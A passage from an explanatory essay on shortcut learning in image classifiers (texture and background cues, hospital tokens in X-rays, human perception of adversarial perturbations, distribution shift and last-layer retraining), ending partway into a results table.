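People also had trouble with the images. Kim and colleagues measured how much 88 participants agreed about what they saw, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. Agreement about the textures was only 0.29, but it rose to 0.80 when the researchers made a new set of pictures that show either a clean shape or a clean texture. A standard ResNet-50 had a texture preference of 0.77 on the old pictures and 0.49 on the new ones, where 0.5 is neutral.

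These new pictures show each cue separately, and Kim and colleagues chose classes that one cue or the other identifies well. The score of 0.49 therefore means that the network recognizes both cues about equally well, but it could still follow texture when the two conflict. The later work leaves the size of the texture preference uncertain and makes it hard to treat that preference as a fixed property of CNNs. It does not overturn the finding that ordinary ImageNet training produced networks that relied on small-scale patterns more than people do.

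### Models that also process language

Vision-language models combine an image network with a language model, so users can ask questions about a picture. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) tested many such models from 2023 and 2024 on the 2018 images. When the models chose from a list of labels, their shape shares ranged from 52.9% to 73.8%, compared with 22% for an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 and 96% for people.

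Gavrikov and colleagues varied one model's shape share from 49% to 72% by changing only the prompt, with little effect on how often it named one of the two cues. The image network must therefore have passed on information about both shape and texture, so a model can detect a cue without using it for its answer.

More recent work also links language to a preference for shape. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that when texture and shape conflicted, standard image networks mostly classified by texture, while networks trained with guidance from language relied much more on shape. Kim and colleagues found a consistent shape preference in OpenCLIP models, which learn from images paired with text, although tests with the 2018 images had not shown a clear one.

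Training with language hasn't removed visible shortcuts in general. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) presents a test built from real questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly because of a misleading cue. It covers 124 kinds of cue, with one realistic and ten synthetic questions for each. The best of 15 vision-language models answered 37.1% correctly. Because the test started from one model's mistakes, this result is little evidence of how often such mistakes occur in ordinary use, but it shows that other models share many of them.

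### Unfamiliar places and swapped backgrounds

Biologists monitor wildlife with camera traps, fixed cameras that take pictures when they detect heat or movement. The background therefore stays nearly the same from one picture to the next. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, trained a network on pictures from ten locations in the American Southwest. They tested it on pictures from other days at those locations and from nine new locations in the same region.

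The network mislabeled 19.1% of the animals at familiar locations and 41.0% at new ones. The mix of species was similar overall, so it probably doesn't explain the difference. When Beery and colleagues cropped the pictures to a box around each animal, the error fell by slightly more than half at both, to 8.1% at familiar locations and 19.6% at new ones. If the wider background were the main cause of the difference, cropping should have removed a larger proportion of the error at the new locations. Some background remains inside each box, and locations also differ in lighting, type of camera and viewing angle, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributes.

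In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) sorted ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes, such as dog, insect and vehicle, and separated each object from its background. Networks that were trained only on the backgrounds classified around 40% to 50% of new pictures correctly, compared with 11% for guessing. The backgrounds therefore carry information about the label that generalizes beyond the training set.

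They next measured how much networks trained on whole photographs use this information. Cutting an object out and pasting it elsewhere leaves traces that might confuse a network whatever the new background is. Xiao and colleagues therefore compared two sets of pasted pictures. In one, each object's background came from another picture of its own class, and in the other, it came from a picture of a random class. A ResNet-50 trained on the nine classes scored 89.9% on the first set and 75.6% on the second, so accuracy was 14.3 percentage points lower when the background no longer fit the label. For a ResNet-50 trained on all of ImageNet, the difference was 6.0 points, and Xiao and colleagues could not explain why it was smaller.

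The worst cases are much worse than these averages. For 87.5% of the objects, at least one background made the network give the background's class instead of the object's. A few backgrounds were especially effective, including one from an insect photograph that made the network answer "insect" for up to 52% of objects that were not insects.

People use context too. In their 2020 review, Geirhos and colleagues cite evidence that people recognize objects faster in expected surroundings, but that their performance drops much less than classifiers' does when the context is missing.

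### Which hospital took the X-ray

The same review gives a medical example of a shortcut that can produce a good score but is almost useless to a doctor. In 2018, Zech and colleagues reported that a network for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays did well on scans from the hospitals that had supplied its training data but surprisingly badly on scans from other hospitals. The network had learned to identify the hospital system almost perfectly, for instance from a metal token that staff placed in the picture. Pneumonia was more common in scans from some hospitals than others, so identifying the hospital helped the network predict the diagnosis.

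As an example with invented numbers, suppose two hospitals supply equally many scans, and 30% of the scans from the first show pneumonia but only 1% from the second. A program that uses only the token gives every scan from the first hospital a higher risk than any scan from the second. If one sick patient and one healthy patient are picked at random from the whole collection, the sick patient comes from the first hospital with probability 30/31, and the healthy one comes from the second with probability 99/169. Counting ties as half, the program ranks the sick patient higher about 78% of the time.

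Within either hospital, the same program ranks a sick patient above a healthy one only 50% of the time, because every patient there has the same token. Token and disease are correlated across the whole collection, and a held-out test with scans from both hospitals would show the same correlation.

### Why training favors these cues

A network can classify most ImageNet photographs from small-scale cues, without using an object's outline. Wieland Brendel and Matthias Bethge built networks called BagNets, which process an image only in small patches and can't combine distant parts into an overall shape. Geirhos and colleagues reported in 2018 that with patches 9 pixels wide, each less than a six-hundredth of the picture, the right label was among a BagNet's five best guesses for 70.0% of ImageNet photographs. With patches 33 pixels wide, the figure was 86.4%.

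Such cues are also easy to compute. Grass looks much the same across a field, so one small filter can detect it anywhere, while recognizing a cow's outline requires combining edges from distant parts of the picture.

Once an easy cue has lowered the loss, training does less to strengthen other features. Take two labels, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. Let a shape feature $s$ always equal $y$, and let a background feature $g$ equal $y$ with probability $q$. The network computes a score $w_s s + w_g g$ and turns it into a probability $p$ for the correct label in the standard way. The push that training gives to the shape weight is then

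$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_s} = \mathbb{E}\left[\,1 - p\,\right]$$

At the start, both weights are zero, $p$ is 0.5 for every image, and the push is 0.5. Suppose the network learns the background first and gives it the best weight. Then $p$ equals $q$ where the background fits and $1-q$ where it doesn't, so the push on shape becomes

$$q(1-q) + (1-q)\,q = 2q(1-q)$$

The push is 0.18 if the background fits 90% of the time, and about 0.002, or 250 times weaker than at the start, if it fits 99.9% of the time. Because the push stays above zero, the model in this example would still end up relying on shape if trained long enough. The shortcut is permanent only if the cue never fails in the training images, as with the stars and moons, or if training stops too soon.

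This calculation assumes that the network learns the background first. Researchers often explain this order by a simplicity bias, a tendency of training to find simple rules before complicated ones. The 2020 review by Geirhos and colleagues cites several studies in which the usual training procedure favored simple functions. It also describes networks whose decisions depended only on a single predictive pixel.

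It is hard to say in advance what counts as simple, though. In the star-and-moon pictures, the position rule has to combine height with left-right position, because neither is any use alone. A person might well find "stars have points" simpler, and a convolutional network, because of its design, would not have learned the position rule. Geirhos and colleagues accept that what is easy to learn depends on the network's design, the data, the loss and the training procedure together, and that researchers can make strong claims only about simple cases. But they also write that networks always learn the easiest solution, which can't be tested without a measure of ease that is independent of what the network learned. The appeal to simplicity as an answer to Goodman ran into a similar difficulty, because simplicity depended on the choice of vocabulary.

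Networks generally use more than one cue. Among the networks that Xiao and colleagues trained on nine classes, the more accurate ones tended to do better on backgrounds alone and to lose less accuracy when the background was wrong. Kim and colleagues compared 32 versions of ResNet-50 and found that those with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to be better at recognizing both clean shapes and clean textures. A bias toward simple rules may explain which cues networks learn first better than which ones they use in the end.

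### Shortcuts without labels

Networks can also learn shortcuts without labels. For example, a network that learns to match altered copies of a picture can use any detail that makes the copies easy to match, even one that has nothing to do with the objects. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024) reports that such failures are widespread in models trained without labels. The researchers traced models' outputs back to the parts of the input that influenced them, and found models whose correct outputs relied on irrelevant features. Engineers often build many applications on one such model, so a single bad feature can affect all of them.

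*The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) had already found the problem in programs that learn what normal images look like and flag unusual ones. The researchers compared the pixels that influenced each program with the pixels people marked as abnormal. Every program sometimes flagged the right image because of the wrong pixels, each in its own way. Combining several programs reduced the effect, which suggests part of it came from the individual programs rather than from a pattern they all found in the data.

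### Shortcuts and intentions

Whether a rule counts as a shortcut seems to depend as much on what the designer wanted as on the rule itself. Geirhos and colleagues admit in their review that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder". If the designer had wanted a program that reports where a shape is, position would have been the right rule for the stars and moons, and shape would have been the shortcut.

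They also tell a story from the psychologist Nicholas Rawlins about rats that seemed to find their way through a maze by telling apart subtly different colors, although rats see color poorly. The rats were smelling the paint. Smell worked well in that maze, and it counted as the wrong solution only because the experimenters wanted to study vision.

A cue that is a shortcut in one task can be part of the subject in another. Burgert and colleagues found that smoothing the texture hurt performance much more on satellite and aerial images than on everyday photographs. Texture largely defines many of the classes in those images, such as fields and residential areas, so using it is hardly a shortcut. Color mattered most in several of their medical datasets, where it can be important for diagnosis.

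One reply is that a shortcut fails on cases its users care about, whatever the designer intended. A biologist who never moves her cameras may be content with a network that uses the background. If she moves them, she should expect an error rate closer to 41% than to 19%. Her plans affect only which error rate matters to her. A program that reads the hospital's token doesn't help a doctor tell which of her own patients have pneumonia, even if her hospital supplied the training data.

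This reply covers too much, because every rule fails on some cases that matter. A network that relies on shape may miss a cow half hidden behind a fence, but nobody would call shape a shortcut for that reason. A shortcut differs in that another attainable rule does much better on the cases in question. Xiao and colleagues showed this for backgrounds. They trained a network on objects pasted onto random backgrounds, and it scored 17.3 percentage points higher than the ordinary network on new pictures of that kind. It was somewhat less accurate on ordinary photographs, where the background usually helps, so someone who classifies only ordinary photographs has a reason to keep the shortcut.

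## Whether people can perceive what the classifiers use

People can see the grass around a cow, but not the change that made a network label a panda as a gibbon. People also miss patterns that they could perceive under other conditions or could learn to use, so a pattern they miss is not necessarily inaccessible to them. Buckner mentions that people may miss non-robust features because their eyes are not sharp enough or because they cannot take in a pattern spread across a whole image. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) argue that networks often rely on features that "humans can see but ignore".

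### Three reasons for missing a pattern

Each of these obstacles has a different remedy. If a pattern is too faint or too fine for the eye, a computer can enlarge it or raise its contrast. If it is visible but nobody pays attention to it, a teacher can point it out. Neither remedy helps much if the pattern is spread too thinly. Studying any one of the 10,000 noisy pixels in the earlier example would hardly help a person, but if a computer displayed their average as a single light or dark patch, anyone could sort most of the images correctly.

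The change to the panda image may simply be too faint to see. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, point out that the change to each pixel is smaller than one step on the brightness scale of an ordinary image file, so the file can't store it. Zhou and Firestone (2018), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, suggest that people may miss changes like this because of the limits of their eyes rather than how they classify objects.

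However, Elsayed and colleagues add that people can't recognize any meaningful structure in the panda perturbation even when it is magnified, so faintness is not the only obstacle. A viewer would still have to learn what the magnified pattern indicates, or combine it over many thousands of pixels.

### Pictures shown for a sixteenth of a second

Elsayed and colleagues tested whether adversarial perturbations affect people at all by making a classification task hard enough for people to make mistakes. They showed 38 people pictures for about 63 milliseconds each, followed by a series of high-contrast patterns that cut short further processing. In each session, people chose between two labels: cat or dog, spider or snake, or broccoli or cabbage.

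The researchers designed each perturbation to fool ten networks at once, since attacks that work on many networks are more likely to work on a new one. They also put a blurring stage in front of each network to imitate human vision's loss of sharpness away from the center of gaze. As a control, they turned the same perturbation upside down before adding it to the picture, which preserved its strength and general appearance but broke its alignment with the picture. The upside-down perturbations changed the answers of two further networks on fewer than 1.5% of images, while the upright ones succeeded 57% to 89% of the time.

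People made more mistakes with the upright perturbations. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues later reanalyzed the experiment in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023) and put the increase in the error rate at 4 to 9 percentage points. To test whether the upright perturbations caused mistakes only by hiding important parts of the picture, Elsayed and colleagues also showed pictures for which both available labels were wrong, such as an airplane perturbed toward "dog" when the choices were cat and dog. For all three pairs of labels, people more often than not chose the label that the perturbation favored.

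These perturbations were visible, though. They changed pixel values by 32 on a scale of 0 to 255. People with enough time usually gave the correct answer, but the perturbations still had some effect. When Veerabadran and colleagues repeated the cat-and-dog task without a time limit, the error rate was 13.5% with upright perturbations and 8.9% with upside-down ones. The experiment is good evidence that people share some sensitivities with networks, but it doesn't test whether people respond to changes they can't see.

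### Two nearly identical pictures

Veerabadran and colleagues then tested much smaller perturbations, with maximum changes of 2, 4, 8 or 16 brightness levels. Participants viewed two versions of the same photograph side by side, for as long as they wanted, and chose which looked more like, say, a cat. Both versions showed the same object, so the object couldn't determine the answer.

In one experiment, with 389 people, the photograph showed the animal or object in the question. One version had a perturbation that made networks more confident of the correct label, and the other had one that made them less confident. In another experiment, with 396 people, the photograph showed something else. One version had a perturbation toward "cat", for example, and the other had the mirror image of that perturbation. Averaged over all perturbation sizes, people chose the version perturbed toward the animal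 or object in the question more often than chance, by about 4 percentage points in the first experiment and 6 in the second.

A further experiment, also with 389 people, tested whether people were just choosing the sharper or less distorted picture. The two versions had perturbations toward different classes, such as cat and truck. In some blocks people were asked to choose the more cat-like version, and in others the more truck-like one. Someone who always preferred the sharper picture would pick the same version both times, but people's choices depended on the question. The average bias was again about 6 points.

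With changes of only 2 brightness levels, people in this last experiment chose the version that matched the perturbation 52% of the time. A network that had played no part in making the perturbations did so 85.3% of the time. To put these figures on a common footing, suppose that someone detects the difference in a fraction $k$ of trials and guesses in the rest. The expected score is

$$k + \frac{1-k}{2} = \frac{1+k}{2}$$

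so 52% corresponds to detecting the difference in 4% of trials, and 85.3% to detecting it in about 71%. An effect as small as the human one is easy to miss in a small study. If each person's 96 scored trials were divided equally among the four sizes, the 389 people made about 9,300 choices at the smallest size. Pure guessing would then rarely give a result more than one percentage point from 50%.

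This is the best evidence that people respond to some of the faint patterns in ordinary adversarial examples. We can infer little from it about adversarial bugs, because the perturbations had to fool six networks together and keep working when the picture was rotated, shrunk or shifted. But it doesn't establish that people respond to non-robust features. A perturbation toward "cat" might also slightly strengthen a visible feature of cats, similar to how robust features leaked into the relabeled training sets.

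Another experiment by Veerabadran and colleagues makes this alternative plausible. They asked 396 people to compare perturbations from convolutional networks with ones from self-attention networks, in which any part of the image can directly influence any other. People chose the self-attention version about 61% of the time. Those perturbations contained more edges, and people's choices were weakly correlated with the difference (0.16, where 1 is a perfect correlation). People already use edges to recognize objects, so some of the signal may have been an ordinary visible cue at very low strength.

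The results also suggest that people can respond to a network's perturbations even if the network doesn't closely resemble the eye. Elsayed and colleagues had suspected their blurring stage was important, but Veerabadran and colleagues found that adding it did not reliably strengthen the effect by much. They attribute the shared sensitivity to complex statistical regularities in natural images, which both people and networks pick up.

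### Guessing the machine's answer

Zhou and Firestone instead tested whether people can work out which label a machine gave to a strange picture. They recruited 1,800 people for eight experiments. Some of the pictures were abstract patterns or colored static that networks had labeled as familiar objects. Others were handwritten digits with altered pixels, photographs with a small noisy patch in the corner, or computer models of objects with misleading surface patterns. None of the methods used to make these pictures was designed with human vision in mind.

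In the first experiment, people chose between the machine's label for an abstract pattern and a random label from another picture. They picked the machine's label 74% of the time, and 98% of participants picked it more often than chance. Zhou and Firestone described the later results mainly by the percentage of people who did better than chance, which can be high even when people usually disagree with the machine. Dujmović and colleagues later calculated the average agreement from the same data.

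| Task | People above chance | Average agreement | Expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract pattern: machine's label or a random one | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
| Abstract pattern: machine's first or second choice | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| Abstract pattern: guess the machine's label from 48 | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Abstract pattern: say what it is, from 48 labels | 90% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| Colored static: match a label to one of 8 pictures | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
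| Altered digit: 9 choices | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photograph with a noisy patch: 2 choices | 87% | 73.5% | 50% |
| Model of an object: 2 choices | 83% | 59.6% | 50% |

In the experiments with 48 labels, Zhou and Firestone counted a person as above chance if they matched the machine on at least two of the 48 pictures, and also counted half of those who matched it on one. Dujmović and colleagues calculate that about 45% of participants choosing labels at random would pass this test. In both 48-label experiments, every participant agreed with the machine on fewer than half the pictures.

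Agreement also depends on which other labels people can choose from. A network labeled one picture of a bright orange curve "volcano" with over 99% confidence. If the other options are unrelated objects, "volcano" is a reasonable guess. Dujmović and colleagues instead offered "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", which can also have a bright orange curve. They tested ten pictures on 200 people, giving half of them similar-looking alternatives and the other half random ones. Agreement averaged 28.5% with the similar-looking alternatives and 49.8% with the random ones, where guessing gives 25%. In another of their experiments, people agreed no more often than chance with the labels that networks confidently gave to newly made images resembling television static.

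These experiments tested visible patterns, and the pictures didn't have to look like ordinary photographs, so they provide almost no evidence about faint non-robust features. Zhou and Firestone themselves doubt that anyone could see a gibbon in the panda image. The experiments do show that people can notice a cue the network uses, such as a color or a curve, without thinking it is enough to identify one object. Zhou and Firestone were more cautious about the similarity between people and machines in the journal version of *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, where they allowed that there may be other reasons to doubt it.

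Zhou and Firestone also found that people got better at matching labels to static images over eight trials, but this is weak evidence that they learned to see anything new in the images. All eight images stayed on the screen throughout, and each went with one label, so by the last trial a person could have ruled out most of them using their earlier answers.

### Is the comparison fair?

People can say a cloud looks like a dog without believing it is one, but Zhou and Firestone point out that a classifier with a fixed list of labels can't express this distinction. In *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?* (2021), Buckner argued more broadly that researchers who compare machines with people often measure the machine against an idealized picture of human thought, and count it as a defect when the machine does something that people also do under similar conditions. He had earlier criticized research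 on animals for the same bias, which he called "anthropofabulation".

The experiments with people partly support Buckner. Researchers had long assumed that adversarial perturbations didn't affect people, but hardly anyone had given people a task that could reveal an effect. Describing a picture in any words, with unlimited time, is a different task from the one a classifier performs.

But the difference remains even when the task is fairer. When Veerabadran and colleagues gave people and a network the same two-way choice, the network's choices still followed the smallest perturbations far more often than people's did. A forced choice also can't fully explain the orange curve, because the network that saw it chose "volcano" with almost complete confidence even though "lighter" and "missile" were on its list. Comparisons can also be biased in people's favor, for example when a researcher offers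 them only implausible alternatives to the machine's label.

### Perturbations from robust networks

People respond much more strongly to perturbations made with adversarially trained networks. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) had 119 people sort pictures into nine categories, such as dog, bird and crab, after seeing each picture for 200 milliseconds. The perturbations had a total size of up to 30, on the same measure as the CIFAR-10 attacks of size 0.5. A perturbation of size 30, spread evenly, changes every number in a picture by about 0.077, or 20 brightness levels. Random changes of that size barely affect how well people recognize objects, and two ordinary photographs typically differ by about 130.

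When perturbations from a robust network only had to disrupt the original label, people stopped reporting the original category about 90% of the time. When the perturbations were targeted at a particular category, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Perturbations from an ordinary network had no targeted effect, and neither did blending in a photograph of the intended category within the same limit. The robust network's perturbations were therefore a much more efficient way to change what people see.

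This may be consistent with the small effects that ordinary networks' perturbations had in Veerabadran and colleagues' experiments, because the tasks differ. When people choose among nine categories, the original object usually determines their answer, so a bias of a few points would be hard to detect.

Gaziv and colleagues tested the features that remain after adversarial training, so their results can't show that people perceive non-robust ones. If anything, the contrast between the two networks suggests that adversarial training removes features that people hardly respond to and leaves ones that they do. Consistent with this, *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) reports that people recognized images generated from a robust network significantly better than those from a standard one.

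Robust networks still don't categorize images as people do. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures, each of which two robust networks confidently labeled differently. Sixty people then chose between the two labels. Each of the four networks matched people's choices about half the time (48.6% to 51.3%), while the majority answer of other people matched a person's choice at least 85% of the time.

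The two networks gave opposite answers on every picture, so exactly one of them agreed with whichever label a person chose. The four networks' scores therefore had to average about 50%, however closely the networks resembled people in general. The scores do show that none of the four was clearly closer to people than the others. Seventeen other robust networks provide a better test, because Reznik and colleagues hadn't used them to make the pictures. On the same pictures, these networks agreed with people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.

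The fact that people can perceive a feature is only weak evidence that it is a property of the object, even if they agree perfectly with a network. Suppose a photograph of a dog is altered using a robust network, and most people then report a crab. People and the network are responding to the same pattern, but the animal photographed was a dog. People can also see lens flares and the metal tokens that hospital staff place in X-rays, and neither is a property of the object being classified.

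### Sex in the retina and race in X-rays

Neural networks have extracted information from medical images that specialists didn't know was there. Ryan Poplin and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction of cardiovascular risk factors from retinal fundus photographs via deep learning*, trained a network on photographs of the back of the eye from 284,335 patients. Eye specialists had no way to tell a patient's sex from such a photograph. Given one photograph of a man's eye and one of a woman's, the network could tell which was which about 97% of the time. Maps of the pixels that influenced its predictions highlighted areas such as the blood vessels and the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye.

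Later researchers identified some of the differences and taught them to doctors. In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023) trained their own network to recognize sex and used maps of influential pixels to propose 14 possible differences between male and female eyes. Nine of these held up in a second set of photographs, and five of the nine in a third. In men's eyes, for example, the network of blood vessels was longer and had more branches, and the area around the optic disc was darker. Twenty-six ophthalmologists did no better than chance at telling a patient's sex before they learned about the differences, and much better afterward.

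So people could see at least part of the information but had not been paying attention to it. Repeating the measurements on new photographs also makes it unlikely that these five differences were accidents of one dataset, and they are unlikely to be quirks of the network because they are measurements of the eye. The network may well use other cues too, and the doctors' improvement doesn't show that people could learn those.

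The doctors' earlier failure to see them was very weak evidence about whether the differences were real. How strongly such a failure suggests that a pattern is an artifact depends on how often people also miss real patterns. Suppose people miss 95% of faint artifacts and 90% of equally faint real patterns. Learning that they miss a particular pattern then multiplies the odds that it is an artifact by 0.95/0.90, or only about 1.06.

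The case of race is harder to interpret. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (2022), Judy Gichoya and colleagues trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race. Given an X-ray from a patient of a particular race and one from a patient of another race, the networks gave the first a higher score for that race 91% to 99% of the time, depending on the dataset. They also did well with chest CT scans and mammograms. Radiologists don't know how to read race from such images. The networks still did well on X-rays filtered so heavily that the researchers could no longer recognize them as X-rays.

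Confounding could explain the result, because patients of different races may differ in weight or illness, or go to hospitals with different equipment. Gichoya and colleagues tested several such explanations. Predictions of race from body-mass index alone ranked pairs of patients correctly only 55% of the time, and predictions from diagnoses did so 61% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. Neither comes close to explaining the result, but other confounders remain possible.

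William Lotter described one such influence in *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024). In two large collections of chest X-rays, the way staff had taken and processed the images affected the networks' predictions of race, partly because these technical factors differed between racial groups in the original data. Some of what the networks used may therefore reflect how hospitals treat and X-ray patients rather than the patients' bodies. Lotter thought many factors probably contribute, so his result doesn't fully explain the networks' ability to predict race.

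Neither medical finding shows that the cues are non-robust, since specialists can miss a feature that withstands any small perturbation, as the retinal vessels probably do. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) studies non-robust features directly and reports that a robust network's features follow the anatomy more closely than an ordinary network's. For race, Gichoya and colleagues could not isolate a cue that a radiologist might learn, so nobody can tell whether radiologists overlook the pattern, cannot see it, or would have to combine information from too much of the image.

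## What happens to these features under distribution shift

Whether people can see a pattern, even trained radiologists, doesn't determine whether it will predict the label in another hospital. To find out which patterns still do, researchers test classifiers under distribution shift, where the images a classifier is used on come from a different source than its training images.

### Three different tests

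A held-out test uses new images from the same source as the training images. A new-source test uses images from a different source, such as camera traps in another valley. An attack test uses images that someone has changed to make the classifier fail. Readers can easily mistake a classifier's result on one of these tests for its likely result on another.

The definition of "non-robust" covers only attacks, so it doesn't determine whether a feature will remain useful on images from a new source. Grass is a robust feature, because no faint change to a photograph removes a meadow, but it doesn't help a classifier recognize a cow on a beach.

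A non-robust feature can survive one change of camera and fail under another of the same size, with no attacker involved. The network that averages 10,000 noisy pixels fails if an attacker moves every pixel by 0.04 against the label. If a new camera instead moves each pixel by 0.04 up or down at random, the changes cancel in the average, and accuracy stays at about 97.7%. But a camera that makes every pixel 0.04 brighter pushes the average above zero for almost every image. The network then gives nearly all images the same label, and its accuracy falls to about 51%.

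The boundary between a held-out test and a new-source test is not sharp. *Robust Machine Learning by Transforming and Augmenting Imperfect Training Data* (2023) notes that accuracy can drop significantly even on a second test set built by repeating the original procedure. New sources are also harder to define than attacks. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) points out that researchers can write down exactly which changes an attacker may make, while generalization to new sources is more abstract.

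Two sources can differ in how common each label is, in how the images look (through snow, blur or a different lens), or in how a cue goes with the label. Shortcuts fail mainly because of a change in how the cue goes with the label. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) gives a common definition, which divides an image into core features $x^c$ and spurious features $x^s$ such that

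$$P_{\text{train}}(x^c \mid y) = P_{\text{test}}(x^c \mid y), \qquad P_{\text{train}}(x^s \mid y) \ne P_{\text{test}}(x^s \mid y)$$

For example, cows have the same shapes in both sources but stand on grass less often in the second. By this definition, a feature is spurious only relative to a pair of sources.

### When the best rule follows the background

Suppose that cows and camels are equally common and that the background matches the animal in 95% of training images, with cows on grass and camels on sand. Shape indicates the right animal in 90% of images, and its mistakes are independent of the background's. Let $g$ be $+1$ for grass and $-1$ for sand, and let $s$ be $+1$ for a cow's shape and $-1$ for a camel's. The best rule adds up the evidence as log-odds:

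$$\ln\frac{P(\text{cow})}{P(\text{camel})} = g\,\ln\frac{0.95}{0.05} + s\,\ln\frac{0.90}{0.10} \approx 2.94\,g + 2.20\,s$$

The background has the larger weight, so it determines the answer whenever the two cues conflict. The rule is therefore correct exactly when the background indicates the correct label.

| Images in which the background matches | Best training rule | Shape alone |
|---|---|---|
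| 95% (training conditions) | 95% | 90% |
| 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 50% | 50% | 90% |
| 5% (match reversed) | 5% | 90% |

The rule that follows the background does better than the rule that follows shape when the background matches the label in more than 90% of images, and worse below that. A drop from 92% to 88% therefore reverses their ranking. *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think* (2023) reports similar behavior in trained networks, where one model's advantage can disappear when the shift gets slightly stronger.

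*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses the same design in a simulation with color and shape. As the share of training examples in which color matched the label rose to 98%, training accuracy rose toward 99%. On a test with the match reversed, accuracy fell to 14%, while a model that used only shape stayed near 85% on both. A model that always followed color would have scored 2% on the reversed test, so the trained model probably still used shape in some cases.

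The trade-off also appears in photographs of traffic. *Towards Single-Source Domain Generalized Object Detection via Causal Visual Prompts* (2025) describes an experiment with buses and trucks that strengthened the match between color and vehicle type from 0.75 to 0.9. Accuracy on trucks rose by 4.2%, but the detection score for trucks on an unbiased test set dropped by 21%.

### Waterbirds

Waterbirds, a dataset from *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), is a standard test of distribution shift. It combines pictures of waterbirds and landbirds with separate pictures of land or water, which gives four groups. Waterbirds on land and landbirds on water are rare in the 4,795 training images.

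*Distributionally Robust Post-hoc Classifiers under Prior Shifts* (2023) reports that a normally trained network was 98.1% accurate when the four groups had the same proportions as in training. Accuracy was 88.1% when the groups were weighted equally and 70.7% in the worst group. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs in which gender is the misleading cue, the same three figures were 95.3%, 81.2% and 44.9%.

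These drops are large but much smaller than those in the cow example. A network that used only the background would score close to 0% on waterbirds on land and about 50% overall when the groups are equal in size. The Waterbirds network evidently used the bird as well and often gave it more weight than the background.

Worst-group accuracy varies with the details of training. *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022) reports 60% accuracy on the minority groups with ordinary training and 83% with Group DRO, a method that concentrates training on whichever group has the highest loss. The Group DRO result required someone to label the background of every training image as well as the bird, which is possible only if people already know what the misleading cue is.

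### Retraining the last layer

In the cow example, shape changes the best rule's confidence but never its answer. The lowest possible loss is 0.199 for a network that uses only the background and 0.119 for one that also uses shape, although accuracy is 95% for both. Training therefore pushes a network to learn shape even when doing so wouldn't improve its accuracy on a held-out test.

*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) uses this. A network's last layer computes the answer from features the earlier layers produce. Engineers keep the earlier layers fixed and train a new last layer on a small set of images in which every group is equally common. For cows and camels, the weight on the background would fall from 2.94 to 0, while the weight on shape would stay at 2.20. The network would then score 90% whatever the background.

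If fitting a new last layer works, the earlier layers must already have produced the intended feature, because the last layer can only recombine their outputs. A failure under distribution shift is then weak evidence that a network has not learned what a cow looks like, because it may have learned this but given it too little weight.

Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested last-layer retraining on realistic medical data. They found that it can raise accuracy in the worst group, but that the retrained network remains susceptible to misleading cues.

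One possible reason is that a shortcut can keep the intended feature from developing. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) studies a small network whose intended rule is "exactly one of these two inputs is on". Neither input predicts the label by itself, so the network has to combine them. The paper adds a third input that predicts the label by itself, though in general imperfectly, and proves that this shortcut competes with the intended feature and eventually suppresses it. The shortcut always dominates when its correlation with the label is as strong as possible. The proof covers only this kind of network, but where suppression is complete, training a new last layer cannot recover the intended feature.

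The optimizer, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights, also affects how much of the intended feature the network learns. In an experiment with artificial data, *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) trains networks with two common optimizers, SGD and Adam, then retrains the last layer of each to see how well it can reproduce the intended rule. The network trained with Adam contained more of the intended rule and less of the shortcut. *Deep Attention Reweighting* (2026) reports that retraining works better when the original training includes an extra term that encourages the network to learn more features, so ordinary training had not learned those features as well as it could have.

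Balancing the images also corrects only for the cue someone thought to balance. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the mix of images within the groups of a colored-digit dataset, and accuracy after retraining fell substantially.

### Networks that tie on the held-out test

Suppose shape, like the background, predicted the correct label 95% of the time. A network that relied on the background and one that relied on shape would get the same score on a held-out test. If the relationship between background and label were reversed, the background network would score 5% and the shape network would still score 95%. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified when it can produce many models that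 do equally well on held-out data but behave differently in use. Even the random starting weights may then determine which model an engineer gets.

*ImageNet-Hard* (Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) reports such a tie. The table gives the percentage of images that each of six networks labeled correctly, on ordinary ImageNet photographs and on images from three other sources. ObjectNet contains photographs with controlled backgrounds and viewpoints, and the renditions include artworks and other depictions of objects.

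| Network | ImageNet | ObjectNet | Sketches | Renditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
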